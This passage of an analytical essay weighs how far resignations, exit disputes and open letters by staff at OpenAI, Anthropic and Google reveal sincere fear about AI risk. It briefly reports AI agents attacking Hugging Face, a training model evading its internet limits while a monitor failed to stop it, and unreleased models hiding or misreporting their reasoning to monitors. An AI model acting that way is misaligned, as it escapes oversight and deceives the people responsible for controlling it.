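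Microsoft employees protested against the company's sales of cloud services and AI to the Israeli military. Two engineers interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025. Microsoft dismissed one and told the other, who had already given notice, to leave at once. In August it dismissed more employees after a sit-in at its president's office. These people took a much greater risk than the signers of 2018. Careerism is a poor explanation, since they were unlikely to gain professionally and were protesting about a war that many had followed closely. However, they mainly believed that the military customer was doing wrong, not that AI in weapons was dangerous in itself.

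In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company's president credited that reporting. Protesting staff had been demanding an end to the contracts for more than a year, which may have helped to make the story important, but the new evidence seems to have been the immediate cause.

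Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. Many signed anonymously, which reduced the risk of retaliation from their employers. If the organisers checked that these signers were real employees, readers can also rule out a wish for public credit as their motive.

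OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She objected that the company had announced the deal before settling its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but she did not oppose all military uses of AI. Like Parnas, she stated a narrow objection, which is easier to believe from someone who accepts the general purpose of the work. It is hard to judge how much she sacrificed by leaving, because outsiders do not know what shares she gave up or what other offers she had.

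Within days of signing the agreement, OpenAI announced changes that added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans. Kalinowski left after that announcement, so her resignation cannot have caused the changes. The staff letter may have contributed, but customers, journalists and rival companies were criticising the deal in the same week, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their influence from that of its own employees.

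## Staff who left AI companies over safety

Kalinowski objected to one Pentagon contract. Others have left AI companies because they believed the technology itself could escape human control or kill enormous numbers of people. Most of them explained themselves in public within days, whereas Rotblat's memoir came 40 years later. But outsiders rarely know what these people gave up by leaving, what their next jobs offer or what their contracts forbid them to say.

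### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. He was 75 and also said it was time to retire. He would probably have left soon anyway, so his departure alone is weak evidence that he was alarmed.

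Geoffrey Hinton's statements are better evidence. He was already famous and wealthy when he warned that the field he had helped to found might threaten people. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, but also that Google had acted very responsibly, which someone with a grudge would have had no reason to add. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

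### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would bar him from criticising the company for life. It had asked departing staff to do this since at least 2019, and those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

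His refusal to sign is stronger evidence than his resignation. Someone with no criticism to make would have lost nothing by signing, and would probably not have given up most of his family's wealth for publicity. The refusal shows that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, but it does not show that his criticism was right. He was still bound by a duty of confidentiality, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets.

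The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. He had expected to lose them, which tested his resolve as the expected loss of military contracts had tested Parnas's. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI.

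The episode also changed how to interpret the silence of former OpenAI employees before May 2024. They may have had no complaint, or they may have signed the agreement, which forbade them even to mention that it existed. Anthropic had used such agreements too, though on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance deals had included them, and said that those who had signed were free to speak.

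Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), also resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*), and joined Anthropic the same month. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI later that year because its culture had changed after so many important staff left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. She thought she could do more to protect people from outside. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025).

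Lists of such departures can mislead. Fortune included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, among the AGI safety researchers who left in 2024. Schulman went to Anthropic to work on alignment, but he said a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton and a mathematician by training, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays an interview he gave to *The Wall Street Journal*.

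He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" and racing towards AI that could improve itself. The people building AI, he wrote, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He expected readers to dismiss this as marketing and argued that the opposite was true. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying that many executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

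He also tried to explain why people with such beliefs keep working. Many OpenAI staff, he thought, had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they expected no competitor to act responsibly and concluded that they had to build advanced AI first. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and thought preventing a worldwide race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked other researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions.

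Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees there must stay for six before any vest, as he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. If he had posted the same words in November, he could have kept his first shares. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, wrongly gave his time at "the lab" as three years, in which case much of his stake would have vested.

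A sceptic can still find reasons for him to leave early. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into real computer systems, so a warning in September was likely to get more attention than one in November. Coxon had also kept his OpenAI shares, which presumably made the loss at Anthropic easier to bear. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said he was leaving the industry altogether, so a better offer from a rival does not explain his decision. He was also harsher about OpenAI, where he still owned shares, than about Anthropic, where he had none, which is the reverse of what someone trying to protect his investments would have done.

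In interviews that week, he made a much narrower accusation. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told *WIRED* Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he knew. He also said that AI did not yet threaten civilisation.

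He evidently thought that joining the race was itself irresponsible, however careful the company was, which would reconcile this with "neither company is acting responsibly." According to Reporter.gr, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he feared but almost no evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic.

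Coxon's four months at Anthropic were also a short time in which to notice the company lowering its standards. In February 2026, before Coxon arrived, Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, repeats the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that the revision abandoned the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Someone who had worked there since 2023 might have called the change a compromise.

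### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report, mistakenly gives his estimate as under 10 per cent; Stanciuc and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) both quote the post itself, which has the higher figure. In a second post, also reported by KSL, Hubinger said that Anthropic's own Risk Report gives present AI little chance of gaining such power.

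According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

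These replies are unusual. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos did not know why he had left. Hubinger and Marks were better placed than any journalist to know what Anthropic's staff believed, and they confirmed Coxon's account of it to a very large audience while still working there. The risk they took was probably small, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns about the dangers of AI himself.

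Hubinger and Marks did not confirm all of Coxon's claims. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years and is compatible with a much smaller chance by 2030. In their quoted words, neither endorsed the claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and unlike Coxon, both stayed.

Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control. The real difference is larger, since the survey's questions set no ten-year limit. Concern as strong as Hubinger's is more common inside Anthropic than among researchers generally, perhaps because staff there see more or because worried people apply to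 work there.

An Anthropic spokesperson told CNN that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and had built some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. According to Gonzales, Anthropic has also argued that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate, which is close to what Coxon wanted.

Critics mostly said that he had told them nothing new. Gizmodo called his message "not-at-all breaking news", and he agreed that he was revealing no secrets. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that he had left open what anyone should do about the danger. That is only partly fair, because he had proposed that Anthropic and OpenAI first agree on limits to AI that improves itself, with international agreements to follow. He didn't explain how anyone would enforce them, though.

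### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

Less than four weeks later, David Robinson published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He had helped write its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

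Robinson argued that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method that "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* summarises his two main examples. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked the software company Hugging Face. After OpenAI tightened its security, a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have.

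He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with several layers of protection, so that one faulty part or careless person could not cause a disaster. He also wanted new science before anyone built much more capable systems, to make sure they would behave safely when nobody was watching.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The reply does not settle the disagreement, because Robinson was criticising a method that includes pausing after an incident.

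Outsiders can learn more about the danger from his resignation than from Coxon's, because he had spent years writing the reports on how safe the models are, and his examples are incidents that OpenAI had itself disclosed. As a sacrifice, his resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity, because most people who have been at a company for three and a half years have vested a large part of their shares, and he has not made public what he gave up. After a summer of failures, he might also have wanted to distance himself from the safety reports he had led, a motive Coxon lacked. But his former colleagues could easily use those reports to show any change in his story.

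No colleague at OpenAI is known to have confirmed Robinson's account the way Hubinger confirmed Coxon's. The researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) wrote that Robinson was one of the wisest and most principled people he knew, and that Robinson's conclusion about OpenAI, that its problems were too deep to fix from within, deserved attention. This weakens the suspicion of opportunism, but Matias was outside the company and could not know what Robinson had seen.

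### Sharma, McCoy and Zarkesh

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a sincere but vague letter. Landymore reports in *Doom and Gloom* that he had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the organisation and in society, but he gave no example.

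According to Global News, he also wrote that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he had hoped to. He planned to study poetry. Someone seeking money or influence in the AI industry would be unlikely to choose this, so his letter was probably sincere. But a reader cannot tell whether he thought Anthropic was dangerous, was disappointed with it in some smaller way, or had finished what he came to do.

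Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in early December 2026 with a more specific fear, that humanity might survive and even prosper while machines ruled it permanently. People in the field use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reported that McCoy suggested thinking of "p(zoo)" instead. Someone who was only following a fashion would more likely have repeated the familiar warning about extinction. But McCoy also planned to work full-time on something called Coevolution, apparently McCoy's own project, and a founder can use the attention that a resignation brings.

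Shaya Zarkesh published his resignation letter in December 2026, months after leaving Anthropic. The delay is some evidence that he was not seeking publicity, since publishing on the day he left would have drawn more attention. If colleagues received the letter when he left, they could check the published version against it, as historians would like to do with a 1944 letter from Rotblat.

| Person | Role and time employed | Shares | Limits on speech | Next step | Belief stated | Support from colleagues |
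|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Senior researcher, ten years | Not known | Said he left to speak freely | Retirement | AI may come to threaten humanity | Google defended its approach |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Researcher, about two years | Risked all of them, later kept them | Refused non-disparagement, still bound by confidentiality | AI forecasting | OpenAI would not act responsibly around AGI | Leike made a related criticism a month later |
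| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Led a safeguards team, about three years | Not known | Not known | Poetry degree | The world is in peril from several crises | Not known |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, four months | Left before any vested, kept those in OpenAI | None that prevented criticism | Leaving the industry | Companies are gambling with people's lives | Hubinger and Marks, on what staff believe |
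| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports, three and a half years | Not known | None that prevented criticism | Not known | Companies are not nearly careful enough | An acquaintance outside OpenAI |
| McCoy, OpenAI, December 2026 | Researcher | Not known | None that prevented criticism | Coevolution | People could lose their freedom permanently | Not known |

The column on shares is the most useful for judging sincerity, but it has the fewest entries. Only Kokotajlo and Coxon have said enough about their shares for outsiders to compare their losses with what an insincere person might have gained.

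### People who left without a warning

Many researchers leave AI companies for ordinary reasons. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI, announced in January 2026 that he was leaving after nearly seven years to do kinds of research that were "hard to do" there, according to NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAI'*. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma to start something new, VKTR reports. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which several other safety researchers had quit in protest.

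Journalists tend to group staff who left without saying why together with those who gave warnings. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* described a wave of prominent staff at three companies who were "raising red flags", and opened with Sharma, who had not specified why he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described Johannes Heidecke's exit as OpenAI's head of safety in July 2026 as part of a larger reshuffle of the company's leadership, so despite his title, the departure alone is no reason to think that he was alarmed.

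OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch did not report any connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Being dismissed does not show what a person believes, although what they did beforehand might.

### The case for scepticism

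Sceptics point out that people who have worked at these companies for years are often rich. When Sharma said he would make himself invisible for a while, PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* joked that perhaps his stocks had just vested. Mills makes the same point more seriously about researchers who resigned from Google over safety, presumably after their shares had vested.

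A departure is less informative when the person is rich, because they can afford to leave for a weak reason as well as a strong one. But wealth doesn't show that they are insincere, and someone who keeps shares after leaving has something to lose by speaking out. Robinson presumably still owned OpenAI shares when he called the company's culture broken in a national magazine, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

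Huamani reports that some sceptics suspect such warnings raise the value of AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful. That could explain why executives talk about extinction, but it doesn't fit Coxon well. He had given up his stake in Anthropic before it vested, and a temporary ban on improving models would cut the value of his OpenAI shares. The suspicion applies better to Hubinger and Marks, who presumably do hold Anthropic shares, but telling investors that the company has no plan for its central safety problem is unlikely to raise its value.

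Starting a new AI company is a better reason to doubt that someone left over safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its approach to safety, and by September 2026 their company was reportedly planning to sell shares at a valuation of close to $2 trillion. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Leike, founded Safe Superintelligence within weeks of leaving. A reputation for caution can attract money and talented staff. But Anthropic's founders could not have known in 2021 how much their company would be worth. Leaving to build the same technology more carefully is also consistent with believing it dangerous, since Teller and Oppenheimer both worked on weapons they believed dangerous. Leaving the industry, as Coxon said he would, or leaving to study poetry is stronger evidence of that belief.

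Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and he was soon giving interviews to several news organisations. One person quoted by PC Gamer called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre", and Robinson admitted that his own announcement had become a cliché. Still, Coxon could hardly have counted on this much attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more senior people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023 without such a response. Anyone weighing up the likely attention in advance would have expected a few days of news in the technology press in exchange for giving up a valuable job.

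The most serious objection is that people in this field change jobs often. Robinson wrote that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This is partly due to rapid hiring, but it also suggests that many people have left. Suppose 300 of an AI company's 1,000 staff think their work is dangerous. If 15% of all staff leave in a year for ordinary reasons, and worry drives out another nine of the 300, then 54 worried people and 105 others leave. Learning that someone has left raises the probability that they were worried from 30% to only 34%.

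If 18 of the 54 publish a warning, and three of the 105 also publish one to get attention for a new venture, a published warning raises the probability to 86%. Nearly all the evidence then comes from the warning rather than the departure. If warnings became so profitable that 18 of the 105 published one, the probability would fall to 50%. The value of these letters as evidence therefore depends on their remaining unprofitable, and each success like Coxon's makes the next letter a little harder to interpret.

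In the same example, 246 of the 300 worried people stay, including some who, like Hubinger, are at least as worried as those who leave. Anyone who estimated concern in the company from resignation letters alone would count 18 worried people and miss the other 282.

### Whether a resignation changed company policy

Four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei published a plan for developing AI more cautiously. By the end of September, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump. Сизов (2026), relaying TechCrunch in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, connects the three events and says Coxon's comments led to a wider debate.

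The dates fit that explanation, but they fit others equally well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September, two days before Coxon's thread, that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. In July, more than 1,300 staff at several companies had signed a letter about slowing down. The models' break-ins that summer had alarmed people inside and outside the companies, and Anthropic had already promised to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Amodei would probably have published something similar that month without Coxon, though perhaps not that week or to such a large audience.

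The day after the thread, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He was responding to Coxon, but he had called for regulation before, so Coxon may have affected only the timing.

Only the timing supports claims that Coxon's resignation affected Anthropic's share listing. The company had filed confidentially in June and, when Coxon resigned, was reportedly aiming to list in mid-October. It had filed its public prospectus by late October, according to thezvi, so the resignation evidently did not stop the process. Whether it changed the price investors were willing to pay is unknown.

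Robinson's influence is even harder to find. OpenAI had already paused some training because of the summer's incidents before he left, so his resignation cannot have caused those pauses.

The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements is the only case in which a departure clearly changed a company's conduct. Kokotajlo refused to sign, a journalist published the terms, and within days OpenAI withdrew them and apologised for them. No other event that week explains the decision. The change required little of OpenAI, however, and concerned how it treated former staff. It did not make the models safer or slow their development.

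### What the law protects

In the United States, employees who stay and want to report a danger depend mostly on state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies may not retaliate against employees for such reports or use contracts to prevent them, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

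This law would have given Coxon little protection. He trained models and did not assess their risks, so it probably did not cover him. He also had no violation to report, since he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and his fear was about where competition would lead. In any case, the law does not protect posts on X. Robinson's job was much closer to what the act covers, and a regulator might want to hear about a monitoring system that fails to shut down a model. But he too chose to argue publicly about the industry's culture.

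Federal protection is patchier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, forbids companies to obstruct people who report possible violations of securities law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this. The rule may matter more once AI companies sell shares to the public, because a false statement about safety in a prospectus could mislead investors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but it does not appear to have become law. KSL reported in September 2026 that Congress had so far been unwilling to rein in AI. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked that month, would override some state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying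 that the bill would still let states make their own whistleblower laws.

Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive is broader than California's SB 53 in that it also protects some people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. A safety researcher in California who took internal documents about a catastrophic risk to the attorney general could claim protection under SB 53, but one who gave them to a reporter could not.

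## Open letters from AI company staff

Most worried employees neither resign nor report their company to a regulator. Signing an open letter is a less risky way to object, and people at AI companies have signed several about the dangers of AI since 2023. The consequences for signers have varied widely, depending mainly on what they asked of their own employers.

### The letters of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed at first, and more than 30,000 eventually did. Most signatories were not training such systems themselves. Elon Musk signed, and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Some researchers at Google's DeepMind also signed, and they took more of a risk because they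 were asking their own employer to halt. At first the organisers did not check identities, and the list included people who had never signed.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), hundreds of prominent people signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement committed signers to nothing, and employees of these companies risked little by signing because their chief executives had signed too.

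Signing was riskier in June 2024, when 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, tolerate open criticism, set up an anonymous way to report dangers and not retaliate. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, the New York Post (2024) reported.

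Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, signed by name, and all five had already left. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. No current OpenAI employee did so, which is good evidence that signing looked dangerous there, a few weeks after the company's exit agreements became public.

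### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI could bring about a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. The letter said that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" AI would then advance faster than people could understand or control it. Society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But the letter said every company and country faced competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow them all down together.

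The signers therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, although some journalists reported that they had. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that they had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. A later CNN report carried by KEYT added that they wanted regulation to rein in the big technology companies. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because people could sign without believing that the time to intervene had come or accepting a particular view of the danger. The organisers also avoided the word "pause" and did not mention extinction. As with the milder draft of Szilard's petition, this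 made the text easier to sign but made it harder to infer signers' opinions from their signatures.

The open letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had 1,324 by 2 August, according to Simon Willison's blog, and later reached 1,386. The signers came from nearly a dozen firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also lists Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines.

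Many signatories were senior. Of the first 20 listed, eight worked at Anthropic, including Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Four came from OpenAI or its foundation, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Four worked at Google and three at Meta, including Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The other was John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

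By the day after publication, 76 signers had added comments in a personal capacity, and their reasons differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", much stronger language than anything his employer had endorsed. Dawn Song of Meta stressed that AI agents could already find and exploit flaws in real software. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, thought American support vital to "the liberties of the free world". The comments are better evidence of individual views than the signatures, because the signers chose their own words.

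### When the employer approves

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for tools to pace AI. In a more guarded statement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The next day Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

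An employer's approval removes most of the professional risk of signing an open letter and can even make signing good for a career, since a junior engineer may want to appear on the same list as the chief scientist. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff are worried about AI. If the company is hostile to a letter, perhaps 60 of the worried staff and seven of the others sign, so 90% of the signers are worried. If the company approves, perhaps 210 of the worried staff and 280 of the others sign. The list is then seven times as long, but only 43% of the signers are worried.

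| Statement | Signers | Request | Employers' position | Price for a current employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, March 2023 | Over 1,000 at first, mostly outside the leading companies | Stop training the largest models now | No leading company agreed to pause | Displeasing an employer by asking it to stop |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds, including three company heads | Nothing specific | Company heads signed | Almost none |
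| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13, six of them anonymous | Freedom to criticise and report | OpenAI defended its record | Possible retaliation |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386 | Tools for slowing down later | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Little at those two, less certain at Google and Meta |

Most signers added their names before the public endorsements. Of the 1,386, 1,134 (82%) had signed by the end of the first day. But staff had circulated the text beforehand, and several executives had already signed when the letter came out, so many of these early signers probably knew that their managers would not mind.

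The signers' seniority is still informative. The letter's main factual claim is that companies may be close to automating their research, and people such as Pachocki and Kaplan know how much of that research AI already does. Outsiders cannot check the claim, but hundreds of the signers' colleagues can, and a chief scientist would look foolish if he signed something his own staff knew to be false.

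Schulman wrote that he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher at Anthropic who would accept limits if OpenAI did too can see from the list that hundreds of people elsewhere say the same. This can make an agreement easier to reach even if many signers risked nothing by signing, because they would mostly gain from being believed and have little reason to mislead each other.

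The share of staff who signed is not known, because the published totals do not separate the companies and the companies do not publish how many of their people work on advanced AI. Google and Microsoft each employ well over 150,000 people, so the signers were less than half of 1% of everyone who worked for the firms involved, but few of those employees build AI models. If the relevant group was 20,000 people, about 7% signed, and if it was 5,000, about 28% did. Either would be a large response to a political statement.

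### Doubts that stay inside the companies

Some employees have voiced much stronger concerns in private. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these safely. In internal tests the models had been hard or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

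Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew the consequences of releasing the models feared that executives would put profit first.

An Anthropic spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

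These sources risked more than the people who signed in July, since OpenAI had already dismissed three safety researchers that year over sensitive information. They also got no public credit. But readers cannot tell how many were employees, how senior they were or whether several came from the same team. People who are content with their company also rarely contact reporters, so two dozen sources are good evidence of a serious disagreement but not a reliable measure of how many people are on each side.

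Mills's report also makes the July letter look like a compromise. People who wanted to stop training at once and people who wanted only to prepare for a possible slowdown could both sign it, so the letter hid the disagreement she found four months later.

A survey of company staff with a known response rate would be better evidence, but none seems to be public. Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety researchers are over-represented.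 None of the 12 was a current Anthropic employee. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

Surveys of AI researchers are larger but include many people who have never worked at these companies. Smartmania reports that AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered a question about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment gave a median chance of 10% and an average of 18%. About a tenth of those invited took part. If researchers who put the chance at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about a third of the field, though they were half of the respondents.

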